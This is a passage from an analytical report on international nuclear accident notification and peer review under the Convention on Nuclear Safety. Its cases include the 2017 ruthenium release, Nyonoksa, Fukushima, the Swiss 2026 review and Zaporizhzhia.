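Rosatom denied that any of its plants had had an incident. Rosatom's *FSUE Mayak Production Association is not the source of the exceeded content* carried a statement that Mayak had made no ruthenium-106 sources in 2017 and had not separated ruthenium from spent fuel for many years. Mayak also argued that a typical source holds 1 to 10 curies, too little to have spread so far. This is true but does little to answer IRSN. IRSN's lowest estimate of the release is about 270 times the larger figure, and its preferred explanation involved producing cerium, not ruthenium. TASS reported that Russia's nuclear regulator inspected Mayak from 26 October to 3 November and found no violations that could have caused the release. That December, according to the environmental group Bellona (2017), a senior Mayak official took "a small step" towards admitting that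 the ruthenium could have come from Mayak, but Rosatom maintained its denial.

A Russian institute set up an international commission, which met in January and April 2018 without agreeing on the source of the ruthenium-106. In *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, the European regulators' group, ENSREG, says it asked whether experts could take measurements on site and did not receive a positive answer. ENSREG regretted the lack of a joint conclusion and maintained that the release had come from between the Volga and the Urals.

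If the release came from Mayak, it met most of the conditions for notification, because Mayak is a fuel cycle facility and radioactive material escaped and crossed several borders. The remaining condition is that the release could matter for safety in another country, but the IAEA and IRSN both said the levels in Europe posed no danger to health. Russia could therefore admit to the release even now and still argue that it never had a duty to notify anyone.

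That argument relies on hindsight. A plant manager who discovered a release of 100 terabecquerels some 200 kilometres from Kazakhstan could not have known where the wind would carry it or how thinly it would spread. Based on what was known in the first hours, the release probably "could" have mattered abroad. But nobody outside Russia knows what anyone at Mayak knew then, and the treaty provides no way to find out.

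The IAEA also kept the states' measurements confidential. The campaign group WISE obtained leaked copies and asked the agency to confirm that they were genuine. The agency refused, as did the Dutch nuclear regulator, which said disclosure could cause international tensions. Governments may share more when they can do so privately, but such secrecy also protects a state that has sent incomplete data.

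### Nyonoksa: the claim of a military exception

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five Rosatom employees. Rosatom disclosed the deaths two days later and said the accident had involved "isotopic power sources". Webb (2019) reports in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* that analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies concluded from satellite images and ship movements that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Others suggested a conventional rocket carrying a radioisotope generator. In October, a US State Department official told a UN committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

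Russia did not notify the IAEA. When the agency asked, Russia's emergencies ministry replied that the convention did not apply, because the site was not one of the "facilities for the peaceful use of nuclear energy". It added that radiation in the region was at its natural level.

The treaty's text does not support this reason, because it makes no exception for military reactors. If the missile contained a reactor, the treaty would apply under Moser's reading. If it contained only a radioisotope generator, Russia could have made the better argument that the treaty covers such generators in space objects but does not mention missiles.

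Russia could also have said that the release was too small to matter in another country. No government has produced evidence that it did matter, so Nyonoksa is not a proven breach. The Soviet Union's voluntary 1986 pledge likewise covered only accidents with radiological effects across a border. Russia instead claimed a general military exception, which would also exempt it from reporting a much worse accident.

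Other governments might have learned more from the sensors of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors for nuclear tests from Vienna. Seven of its stations for detecting radioactive particles were operating in Russia. The Moscow Times (2019), citing a simulation that the CTBTO's head had posted, reported that the two nearest to the explosion went offline two days after it, just before any particles were likely to reach them. *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan, 2019) reported that two more stopped on 13 August. Webb's figures imply that five were offline by then and that two had resumed by 20 August.

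Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues". Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sending the data was voluntary and that weapons development was none of the CTBTO's business. Several stations in Russia could have had technical faults in the same week, but the timing makes that hard to believe, because the data stopped when it might have shown what had exploded.

### Iran: reports under attack

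Israel bombed Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on 13 June 2025. Iranian officials told the IAEA the same day that the site had been hit and that radiation levels there had not risen. After the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June, Iran told the agency that radiation outside the sites had not increased. Saudi Arabia's regulator also found no sign of radioactivity from the strikes.

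Iran sent these reports while it was under attack and its leaders were accusing the IAEA of bias. The treaty covers enrichment plants as fuel cycle facilities, but Iran had no duty to notify because no release was likely to cross a border. It also had good reasons to report, since doing so reassured Iranians and the Gulf states, and admitting that Natanz had been bombed revealed nothing Israel did not already know.

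A larger release would have raised the question of whether a deliberate attack can cause an "accident" under the convention. Novotná and Handrlica, in *Playing with Fire at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (2024), argue that it can, because the convention does not distinguish accidents in peaceful operation from those in armed conflict. Their argument concerns the occupied plant in Ukraine but applies equally to Natanz.

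### What the exercises test

The IAEA rehearses the system in exercises called ConvEx. The simplest, ConvEx-1, checks whether national contact points answer an alert at any hour. The IAEA requires them to make contact within a set time, but it does not appear to publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell how many governments meet the limit or whether they are getting faster.

More is public about the larger exercises. In October 2023, thirty countries activated their emergency centres for a simulated accident in Romania, and eight sent field teams, according to the IAEA. The full-scale exercise, ConvEx-3, takes place every three to five years. In 2021 it simulated an accident at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, and 112 laboratories worldwide returned rapid analyses of radiation data, the IAEA reported. The most recent began on 24 June 2025, two days after the American strikes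 on Iran. It was set at Romania's Cernavodă plant, as in 2005, and involved more than 75 countries over 36 hours, according to the IAEA (2025).

These figures measure participation, which has grown large, but are little help in judging speed. Exercises also skip the most difficult decision, whether to disclose an accident, because the host government has already agreed to tell everyone about the simulated one. On 11 March 2011, the IAEA reached NISA within forty minutes of hearing about the earthquake, which would probably count as a success in a contact test, but Japan took more than two further hours to name the plant that was melting down.

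### Two readings of the record

On a favourable reading of this record, governments now report serious accidents quickly because they know that others will detect them anyway. Japan's response to Fukushima fits this reading well. Television cameras were filming the plant and sensors around the Pacific would have found the fallout within days, so Japan would have gained nothing by staying silent. The treaty contributed a contact point in Tokyo, a standard message form and an office in Vienna that was open when the earthquake struck.

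This reading leaves out that detection puts pressure on a government mainly when it also shows whose accident it was. Dozens of countries detected the ruthenium release, but their instruments could identify only a region, not a building, so the government concerned could maintain its denial. Sweden was in much the same position on 28 April 1986, but the Chernobyl accident was too large for the Soviet Union to deny for long.

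Russia denied being the source of a release in 2017 and called the facility military after another in 2019. No party appears to have started a formal dispute over either. The less favourable reading is that the treaty fails when a state can make such claims, but the two cases are better evidence of how little Russia volunteers than of how often states break the treaty. Both involve the same government, and it is not clear that either release could have mattered for safety abroad.

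Whether a state reports an accident seems to depend more on how secret the work is than on who owns the plant. Fukushima's operator was a private company, while Mayak and the Nyonoksa project belonged to the Russian state, which fits the idea that governments find it hardest to report on themselves. But state ownership alone doesn't explain the difference, because state-owned companies in Slovenia and Croatia own Krško, and Slovenia reported a leak there that harmed nobody. That single leak is thin evidence that secrecy matters more than ownership.

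Six events in five countries are too few and too unrepresentative to give a rate of compliance. The record omits any accidents that governments successfully hid, as well as ordinary reports that no newspaper noticed. It is also impossible to know how Japan would have behaved without the treaty. The cases do show that the reporting system can work within hours when a government is willing to use it, and that Russia has twice given the IAEA a denial or a refusal with few visible consequences. The Russian cases are the closer precedent for a government with a secret programme.

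## How does peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety work?

The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers far fewer facilities than the Early Notification Convention. Article 2 limits it to land-based civil nuclear power plants and the storage, handling and treatment facilities on the same site that directly serve them. The treaty therefore covers Fukushima Daiichi, Krško and Taishan, but not the Mayak complex, the naval range near Nyonoksa or the enrichment plant at Natanz. It also excludes research reactors and floating power stations, the latter because they are not land-based, even if they supply civilian towns.

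The treaty covers both state-owned and private nuclear power plants, provided they are civil. It does not define "civil" or let other parties overrule a government's classification of its own reactors. A plant remains covered until its operator has permanently removed the fuel from the core and stored it safely, and the regulator has agreed to a decommissioning programme.

### What a government must do

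Articles 6 to 19 contain the safety duties. Among other things, a party with a nuclear power plant must:

- adopt national safety rules, license and inspect every plant, and enforce the rules, if necessary by suspending or revoking a licence (Article 7);
- give its regulator enough authority, expertise, money and staff (Article 8);
- make the licence holder primarily responsible for safety (Article 9);
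- ensure that experts assess a plant's safety before construction and throughout its life (Article 14);
- test emergency plans regularly, and give nearby states that an accident could affect the information they need for their own planning (Article 16);
- consult nearby parties about a proposed plant that is likely to affect them (Article 17).

Most of these articles require a party to take "the appropriate steps" towards a goal, and the party decides which steps are appropriate. Even the limit on radiation doses is whatever national law prescribes. Two governments could comply with the same article while running very different inspection programmes.

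Article 6, which covers plants that already existed when a country joined, comes closest to requiring a painful decision. The government must review the safety of these plants and urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If a plant cannot be made safe enough, the government "should" carry out plans to shut it down, but the treaty uses "shall" for its firmer duties. The government may consider the country's energy supply and the social and economic impact when deciding the timing. A government that needs the electricity can therefore keep a poor reactor running for some time without clearly breaking the treaty.

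Officials responsible for expanding nuclear power might hesitate to close a plant or delay a licence, so Article 8 requires "an effective separation" between the functions of the regulator and those of bodies that promote or use nuclear energy. It does not require separate ministries or use the word "independent". Japan had been a party to the treaty since it entered into force, but at the time of the Fukushima accident its regulator, NISA, still belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

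The treaty's specific duty to report incidents is domestic. Article 19 requires each party to ensure that the licence holder reports "incidents significant to safety" to the national regulator in a timely manner. This partly fills a gap in the Early Notification Convention, which does not cover reporting by a plant to its own government. Article 19 sets no deadline in hours, but it covers many more events than the Early Notification Convention, because an incident such as a near miss can be significant to safety even when no release is likely.

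Foreign governments have no right to receive these reports. Article 19 also requires parties to ensure that important operating experience is shared with international bodies and with other operators and regulators. This sharing goes through existing channels and has no deadline, so its purpose is to spread lessons rather than to warn anyone. At Taishan, the operator would have had to tell the Chinese regulator about the leaking fuel rods if they were significant to safety, but China would not have had to pass that report to anyone abroad.

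### Why the treaty contains no technical standards

Experts from governments and nuclear safety authorities drafted the treaty at meetings from 1992 to 1994. According to the IAEA (2024), they based the parties' obligations largely on fundamental safety principles for nuclear installations. The preamble refers to separate international guidelines for more detail, and these change from time to time.

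The treaty leaves out detailed standards partly for practical reasons. If it specified how strong a reactor's containment must be, for example, it would need an amendment whenever engineers learned something new, and states would have to consent to each amendment before it bound them. Experts can revise guidelines much more quickly.

The political reason was probably stronger. Binding standards could have put some countries in breach on the day they joined because of their older reactors. Those governments would have had good reason to stay out, even though their reactors worried neighbouring countries most. Article 6 looks like a compromise with them. It brought old reactors into the treaty but let their owners decide how fast to improve them.

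The negotiators also narrowed the treaty's scope to reach agreement. In the preamble, they left radioactive waste to a later convention, adopted in 1997, and proposed more technical work on the rest of the fuel cycle.

Reviewers therefore have no common technical standard to apply. They can ask whether a government's account is convincing and whether the government has kept its earlier promises, but they cannot declare that a plant has breached a limit set by the treaty.

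### Secrets and disagreements

Article 27 leaves each party's secrecy laws intact. Its examples of protected information are personal data, commercial secrets, and information about national security or the physical protection of nuclear plants and materials. A government can leave such information out of its national report, and no other party can check whether it had a good reason. It could also widen the exception by changing its law. If it does share protected information, the other parties must keep it confidential and use it only for the purpose for which they received it.

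The parties' discussions of one another's reports are also confidential. Officials can admit weaknesses more freely when nobody will quote them at home, but the public cannot tell how rigorous the questioning was.

Article 29 requires countries that disagree about the treaty to consult "within the framework of a meeting of the Contracting Parties". It does not provide for arbitration or a court, so no government needed to opt out of either, as thirty-six did under the Early Notification Convention. Regular meetings are normally three years apart, and an extraordinary meeting needs majority support. A country worried about a reactor across the border may therefore wait a long time for formal consultation, although it can talk to its neighbour sooner.

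### Sorting 98 parties into seven groups

The parties have met regularly since 1999. Switzerland's nuclear regulator, ENSI (2025), notes that the COVID-19 pandemic led to the cancellation of the 2020 meeting. The next took place in 2023, six years after the previous one and twice the interval the treaty allows. The tenth cycle then ran to a normal timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | The parties form country groups |
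| 1 September 2025 | National reports are due |
| 15 December 2025 | Written questions are due |
| 16 March 2026 | Written answers are due |
| 13–24 April 2026 | The parties meet in Vienna |

The parties review reports in groups of countries, because it would be impractical for all 98 to discuss every report together. They chose this arrangement at their first review meeting, after considering groups by subject, such as one on emergency planning in every country. The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023) explains that dividing by country allows a group to review each national report in full. It also lets a government send a smaller team, which can concentrate on the reports from its own group. The aim is for parties to "learn from each other's solutions to common and individual nuclear safety problems".

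For the tenth cycle, the parties formed seven groups by a new method. They had adopted it that same month, among thirteen changes meant to keep the process workable as membership grew, according to the IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The IAEA's *《核安全公约》审议过程细则* (2025), the Chinese text of the current guidelines, describes four categories of party:

1. countries with large nuclear programmes;
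2. countries with small programmes, including those building their first plant;
3. countries that have no power reactors but have declared plans for some, or that volunteer to report on other civil reactors;
4. countries with neither reactors nor declared plans, which need only report on their preparations for an accident in a nearby country.

Officials assign countries to groups using a table with one column for each group. They draw countries at random from each of the four categories in turn, starting with the large programmes, and place them across the columns row by row. This gives every group some members with experience of running reactors. If three of the seven countries with the most reactors land in the same group, officials start the draw again. Two may stay together, as China and the United States did in 2026.

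Each group has a chair, a vice-chair, a coordinator who sorts the written questions, and a rapporteur who drafts the results. None of them may serve in the group that reviews their own country.

### From the national report to the meeting

A national report goes through the treaty's safety duties article by article and describes what the country has done about findings from its last review. The regulator usually leads the work, but the guidelines encourage it to involve the companies that run the plants. Canada's regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), wrote the country's tenth report with industry and other government agencies.

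The reports go into a restricted online database, where any party can put questions to any other, including those outside its own group. A country can decline questions that arrive after the deadline. The parties submitted 5,481 written questions in the tenth cycle, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026). Canada received 161 from 30 parties and sent 254 to 22 parties, according to CNSC's *Overview of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

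The public cannot see the database, but a party may publish its own part of the exchange. CNSC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) Questions and Answers for Canada* groups the questions from the 2023 review by treaty article and then by the country that asked. Canada also answered 142 questions about its previous report in CNSC's *Responses to Questions Raised from the Peer Review*, with help from the companies that run its plants. That report was for the cancelled 2020 meeting, so the written part of a review can go ahead even when the delegations never meet.

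Two months before the meeting, the coordinator gives the parties an analysis of the questions. The rapporteur uses it to draft a country review report, a short document setting out the group's conclusions, and uploads the draft two weeks before the meeting. Much of the result is therefore written before the country presents its case in Vienna.

During the first week, the seven groups meet separately. Each country's delegation, normally led by the regulator, gives a short presentation and answers the questions it received. The group then discusses the country's report. Parties from other groups can join the discussion if they submitted substantive written questions about that country. Any other party can watch but not speak. The review includes no plant visits, so the group relies on what the government has written and what its delegation says.

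### What the group can conclude

A group can record four kinds of finding, which the guidelines define:

| Finding | Meaning | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good Practice | A new or revised measure that contributes significantly to safety, has worked in at least one country, is not yet widespread, and would suit others with similar programmes | 22 |
| Area of Good Performance | A significant accomplishment for the country under review, even if others have done the same | 207 |
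| Challenge | A difficult issue that may demand more than day-to-day work, or a weakness that needs correcting | 164 |
| Suggestion | An action needed to carry out the treaty's obligations better | 57 |

Canada earned two of the 22 Good Practices, one for a "regulatory sandbox", a way of assessing unfamiliar reactor designs, and one for training inspectors with virtual reality. Its new Challenge was to finish acting on an independent assessment of safety culture at its regulator. The group also checked four Challenges from earlier meetings. It closed two and left two open, which Canada must report on again next time.

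Different groups may make different findings about the same conduct. The parties introduced checklists to make praise more consistent, but according to the Convention's summary report, the groups still used different methods and reached different outcomes. Counting findings is therefore a poor way to compare countries' safety.

The group must agree on the country review report by consensus, and the country under review is a member of its own group, so it can block a finding it does not accept. According to the IAEA guidelines, the country under review has often already identified its own Challenges. In a September 2026 briefing to their commission, CNSC staff called the peer review "not always robust" and gave as an example that parties "sometimes draft their own Challenges".

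Letting a country propose problems for its own review can be useful. A regulator often knows its country's weaknesses better than foreign reviewers do, and an international finding may help the regulator get money or attention from its own government. But a government that wants an easy review can propose a problem it has nearly solved, and its peers may not know enough to suggest a harder one.

In the second week, all the parties meet together. The rapporteurs present their groups' results, each country can respond, and others can comment. The parties also discuss problems that many of them share, which in 2026 included staffing, extreme weather and supply chains. They then have to adopt a public summary report, again by consensus.

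In 2026 the hardest negotiations concerned the war in Ukraine. Ukraine had told the meeting that it could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia occupies. Other parties disputed how the meeting should report this, and Russia, which attended, could withhold consent like any other party. The summary report describes the loss of control without naming Ukraine or Russia in that passage, and the dissenting statements appear in a separate report by the meeting's president. Canada and like-minded countries demanded an end to the invasion in their own joint statement.

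### Switzerland's review

Switzerland has four operating power reactors and is decommissioning a fifth. Its regulator, ENSI (2025), announced the submission of the tenth Swiss report on 1 September 2025, the deadline. The report also covered research reactors, although the treaty does not require this.

Switzerland already had to answer a Challenge from 2023, when its previous group was concerned about a shortage of qualified staff at the plants, their contractors and the regulator. The country's ban on new nuclear power plants had made the field less attractive to newcomers, while dismantling old ones increased demand for workers. In response, the government cited a 2021 assessment that staffing needs were covered for the next five to ten years. ENSI, the regulator, had added the equivalent of 20 full-time staff since 2022 and created "tandem positions" in which employees pass on their knowledge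 before they retire.

The draw put Switzerland in a group with China, the United States, South Africa, Mexico and nine countries without nuclear power plants. Switzerland received 101 written questions, answered all on time and sent 107 to other parties, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Switzerland* (2026). Many of the questions it received must have come from outside the group, since eight of the other thirteen members sent no written questions to any country.

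In Vienna, ENSI told the group how it had dealt with significant events at Swiss plants since the last meeting. Such presentations can inform foreign governments about incidents that did not require notification, though perhaps years later and in the regulator's own summary. The operator of the Leibstadt plant described the robots and drones it uses to inspect places that people can normally enter only during a shutdown.

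The group recorded no Good Practices or Suggestions but credited Switzerland with four Areas of Good Performance:

- It had volunteered for a European Union review of fire protection.
- It had begun dismantling the Mühleberg plant without delay and removed the last spent fuel ahead of schedule.
- ENSI had developed rules for facilities with low hazard potential.
- It kept updating its analyses of natural hazards and their effect on plant safety.

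The group closed the old Challenge on staffing and set a new one, for Switzerland to "establish an overarching national competence strategy for all stakeholders". The new Challenge came almost directly from the Swiss. A Swiss study had found little risk of losing expertise within ten years but recommended national strategies for the longer term, and Switzerland had told its peers that it had none. The review turned the study's recommendation into a task on which the government must report to other countries.

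The group that reviewed Switzerland praised specific Swiss measures, but its formal conclusions on compliance were that Switzerland had submitted its report, attended the meeting, given a presentation and answered questions. It made no comparable finding that Swiss plants met the treaty's articles on design, assessment or operation. The review therefore only partly supports the statement by Marc Kenzelmann, director general of the Swiss regulator ENSI, in *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026) that the findings demonstrated that Switzerland still had a high level of safety by international comparison.

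In 2021, Switzerland invited an IAEA team of experts to examine its system of nuclear regulation, and the team produced much more criticism than the Convention's review did. It made seven recommendations and thirteen suggestions, and addressed five of the recommendations to the government rather than to ENSI. A visiting team that concentrates on one country is hard to compare with a session in Vienna, but the difference suggests that the Convention's own review can miss a lot.

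ENSI published the country review report although its pages are marked "Restricted", so Swiss voters and politicians can read the Challenge. Switzerland must describe its progress in its next national report, due in the second half of 2028. By then the Swiss may have voted on whether to lift the ban on new nuclear plants, and the result could affect the supply of engineers more than anything their peers recommended in Vienna.

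## Does peer review without enforcement improve safety?

When the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety next meet, in April 2029, other governments can ask Switzerland what became of its competence strategy, but they can do nothing if the answer is weak. The convention rests on the assumption that having to answer will lead governments to run their reactors more safely. The parties keep good statistics on whether governments answer, but these provide very little evidence of whether reactors become safer.

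### Who took part in 2026

The summary reports of the Convention on Nuclear Safety's 2023 meeting and the Convention on Nuclear Safety's 2026 meeting give these figures:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 91 | 98 |
| Attended the meeting | 81 | 87 |
| Filed no national report | 8 | 13 |
| Filed late | 9 | 11 |
| Asked no written questions | 30 | 33 |
| Written questions asked | 5,112 | 5,481 |
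| Questions never answered | 72 | 79 |
| Reports public on the IAEA site at the time | 12 | 12 |

Countries without reactors accounted for nearly all the gaps in participation in 2026. Thirteen parties filed no report and eleven did not attend the meeting in Vienna, and none of these has a nuclear power plant. All thirty-seven parties with a plant in operation, under construction or permanently shut down filed a report and attended.

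Of the parties that filed their reports late, only China had working reactors. It has one of the largest fleets in the world, so a shortage of officials is unlikely to explain the delay. A late report gives other governments less time to study it before their questions are due. Mexico was the only party with a working plant that asked no written questions.

Governments answered about 96 per cent of the questions on time. Bangladesh, Lebanon and Tunisia did not answer the questions they received. Bangladesh's failure to respond matters most because it is building its first nuclear power plant, and foreign experts' questions are most useful before a plant starts running. Governments also learned less than the answer rate suggests. In 2023 the parties complained that some of the answers submitted on time had no technical substance.

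By the 2026 meeting, the IAEA had made only twelve of the eighty-five reports public on its website, though some governments had published theirs domestically. The agency posts the rest ninety days after the meeting unless the country concerned objects.

The parties concluded in the 2026 summary report that a "relatively high number" of parties had only partially met their obligations in the review, and that this limited its effectiveness. The presidents of the two previous meetings had raised the same problem. The parties also admitted that their groups still judged countries unevenly, despite the new checklists. They asked the IAEA to continue training officials, and asked the meeting's president to run a survey on whether the latest changes had worked.

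Missing reports from countries without reactors have little direct effect on safety, because those countries have no plants to describe. It matters more that thirty-three parties asked no written questions, because a country without reactors can still be downwind of another country's reactors.

### What Japan told its peers before Fukushima

Japan complied with the review process. It had filed four national reports by 2010 and completed a fifth that September. The Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010) maintained that the country had "ensured implementation" of the Convention, including the rules on the regulator. Other parties were due to discuss this report at a meeting that opened on 4 April 2011, just over three weeks after the tsunami.

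Readers of the report's introduction could see that the regulator, NISA, lacked independence. NISA was part of the economy ministry, and the organisations that helped it write the report included the same ministry's energy agency and the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the utilities' association. The report also described a national policy of steadily promoting nuclear power, which was to supply 30 to 40 per cent of Japan's electricity or more from 2030.

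Lawyers can disagree about whether this arrangement broke the treaty. Japan could argue that it met Article 8's requirement of an "effective separation", because NISA and the energy agency were separate organisations within the ministry. Čavoški (2013), in *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, argues that Japan failed to comply on the regulator's independence and on the assessment of the site and the plant's design. She uses the IAEA's more detailed safety standards to interpret the treaty's general duties. The standards are not binding and the treaty does not explicitly refer to them, so a government could reject her method.

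Her conclusion about the regulator is persuasive even without the standards, because separation must exist in practice to be "effective". The Japanese parliament's investigation of the accident found "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies had come to control the agency meant to supervise them, as APLN's *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (2020) recounts. If the investigators were right, NISA was not effectively separate from the industry, regardless of its formal structure.

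In 2007, before the accident, an IAEA team visited Japan at its invitation to review its nuclear regulation. The team judged that NISA was independent of the energy agency in practice and suggested only that Japanese law could make this clearer. A visiting team can examine a regulator far more closely than a country group in Vienna can, but this one missed the weakness that the parliament's investigators later considered central.

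Tsunami risk was even harder to detect from abroad. The introduction to the 2010 report listed the re-evaluation of earthquake safety at existing plants as ongoing work but did not mention tsunamis. Japan's official investigators later established that TEPCO, the operator of Fukushima Daiichi, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the site. TEPCO gave NISA that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck. NISA had known since 2009 of a lower estimate that still exceeded the plant's design level, and had not ordered any work. Other governments could have asked about tsunamis, but they would have depended on NISA to tell them what it knew, and NISA had not yet seen the highest estimate.

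NISA was also exposed to international thinking. A chart in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, shows a NISA deputy director-general on the commission that oversees the IAEA's safety standards, and NISA divisions on its committees for nuclear safety and for waste. Peer review is supposed to spread good practice through this kind of contact between experts, which Japan had plenty of.

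Change came after the accident. Within three months, an IAEA mission concluded that Japan had underestimated the tsunami hazard at several sites. The Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Second Extraordinary Meeting* (2012) included a section on what the regulator had done about external hazards before the earthquake. In September 2012, Japan abolished NISA and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the economy ministry. The new regulator issued the next regular report, *National Report of Japan for 6th Review Meeting* (2013).

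### Looking for an effect on safety

No published study appears to isolate the treaty's effect on safety. One reason is that every country with a working nuclear power plant except Iran has joined, and one country is too few for a control group.

Comparing reactor safety before and after the treaty is not a much better test. The Soviet Union had collapsed, operators had begun reviewing one another's plants, and Western governments were paying for repairs to Soviet-designed reactors. Any improvement in the 1990s could have come from these changes.

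In *The Fukushima Disaster and Japan's Nuclear Plant Vulnerability in Comparative Perspective* (2013), Phillip Lipscy, Kenji Kushida and Trevor Incerti compared 89 coastal nuclear plants worldwide on factors such as the height of the site and its sea wall, and the position of its backup generators. They found that Japanese plants were relatively unprotected against flooding by international standards, though protection varied widely both in Japan and elsewhere. They did not set out to test the Convention on Nuclear Safety, so their evidence on peer review is indirect. But the parties had completed four rounds of review before the Fukushima accident, and these had not brought Japan's flood defences up to the level that other members had reached.

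The fate of the Chernobyl-type reactors is more revealing, because concern over those still running in Ukraine, Russia and Lithuania helped produce the treaty, according to an earlier legal commentary that Čavoški quotes. All three countries joined in the 1990s and went through the same reviews.

Lithuania shut its two reactors in 2004 and 2009 because the European Union had made closure a condition of membership and helped pay for it. Ukraine shut the last working reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000 under an agreement with the G7 and the European Union that included financial help. Russia had no comparable offer and still runs several reactors of this type, though its modifications have made them safer than they were in 1986. The two countries that gave up these reactors did so when other governments offered them something substantial in return, but three countries are too few to settle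 the matter.

Smaller effects could easily go unnoticed. A regulator that has to explain its staffing to other countries may get a larger budget the following year, but accident statistics would not show this. Severe accidents are so rare that even decades without one would prove little about whether peer review works.

### Reviews by operators and by the European Union

Peer review has a better record where reviewers visit plants and somebody can act on what they find. American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island. Its teams watch people work at each plant and then grade the plant. The companies insure one another's plants through a mutual insurer that considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a bad grade costs money. Chief executives also learn how their plants compare with everyone else's.

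INPO's best-known intervention concerned Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it shut in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's directors, harshly criticizing the company's management, and its top executives soon left. Joseph Rees tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, and argues that INPO's persuasion depended partly on the regulator, because companies that ignored their peers knew the government could close their plants.

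The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended peer review among operators to the rest of the world in 1989, in response to Chernobyl. Its teams visit plants too, but in most countries no regulator backs it, and it keeps its reports confidential. Before Fukushima, its reviews focused on how people ran a plant and largely left out the plant's design, so they were poorly suited to noticing a sea wall that was too low. After 2011, WANO added design to its reviews and began visiting plants more often.

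Governments and operators have done little to connect their two peer review systems. WANO, the operators' association, asked to observe the 2023 review meeting under the Convention on Nuclear Safety and was invited, but did not attend.

European Union law requires member states to arrange a topical review, which covers one technical subject, at least every six years. The first began in 2017 and examined how countries manage the ageing of their reactors. The second began in 2023 and examined fire protection. Countries publish their assessments, experts from other countries question them, and each government draws up a plan to deal with the findings. Reviewers who cover only one subject can compare countries more closely than a country group that has to cover fourteen articles in one session.

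A binding directive also requires member states to take part in these reviews and follow up on them, and the European Commission can take a state that breaks the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. The Convention has neither visits like those INPO and WANO make nor a court to enforce it.

### How the Swiss amendment became a declaration

After Fukushima, Switzerland tried to put a firmer safety duty into the Convention on Nuclear Safety. In 2013 it proposed adding a paragraph to Article 18, which covers design and construction. The paragraph would have required countries to design and build nuclear power plants with the aim of preventing accidents and, if one happened, avoiding releases that contaminated land outside the plant for a long time. Countries would also have had to apply these objectives to existing plants to identify and make appropriate improvements.

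The last part was the difficult one because most of the world's reactors were decades old, and their owners would have had to pay for changes. It is easier for a government to promise that its next reactor will be modern.

The parties discussed the proposal at their meeting in spring 2014 and sent it to a diplomatic conference, which opened in Vienna on 9 February 2015. The United States led the opposition. Its officials argued that the amendment would take years to enter into force and would then divide the parties into two groups with different duties. Their objection was reasonable, because an amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the parties ratify it, and then binds only those that have ratified. The US Senate would also have had to consent, which no administration could count on.

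Cost was probably just as important. The United States had about a hundred reactors, and critics could have used the new paragraph to demand expensive additions, such as filters on the vents that relieve pressure inside a damaged reactor's containment. In 2013 the American regulator had declined to order these filters for the country's older boiling-water reactors. Swiss plants already had them, so Switzerland was asking for a rule that would cost it much less than it would cost other countries.

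The conference could have adopted the amendment by a two-thirds vote, but that would have achieved little because the United States, which had the most reactors, would never have ratified it. The parties concluded that they could not reach consensus on the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety the same day.

The declaration keeps the Swiss objective for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and timely improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The terms for existing plants are close to what Article 6 required in 1994, and the declaration is not legally binding.

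The declaration did give the parties something to report on. At the 2023 meeting, all but one of the parties with operating plants confirmed in their national reports that they had applied its principles, and the remaining party explained in its presentation how it met them. In 2026, the parties recorded continued alignment with the principles. But these are governments' descriptions of their own conduct, and the declaration's wording lets each government decide what is practicable.

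The European Union meanwhile made a very similar objective legally binding on its own members in July 2014, though many of them also had old reactors. They accepted the duty from an organisation that has a court and regularly makes common rules, which suggests that governments did not oppose such a duty in every setting.

### Who may report on Zaporizhzhia?

Russia has occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest nuclear plant in Europe, since March 2022. Ukraine's regulator cannot enter it, while Russia's regulator, Rostechnadzor, says it carries out supervision and licensing there. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each party to report on plants under its jurisdiction, so a country that reports on Zaporizhzhia is also claiming that the plant is on its territory.

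Russia had already blocked the final document of a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in August 2022 because the text criticised its takeover of the plant, according to PBS's *Russia blocks final document approval at UN nuclear treaty conference* (2022). The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, who also adopt their summary report by consensus, faced the same risk the following March.

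The 2023 review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety unanimously adopted a vaguely worded summary report. It recorded that one party could only partly fulfil its commitments because of armed conflict in the country, but did not mention that Russia had seized a plant. In *Nuclear Safety Convention Review Meeting 2023 was successfully concluded* (2023), the Czech regulator SÚJB, whose head presided over the meeting, called the unanimous adoption a great success.

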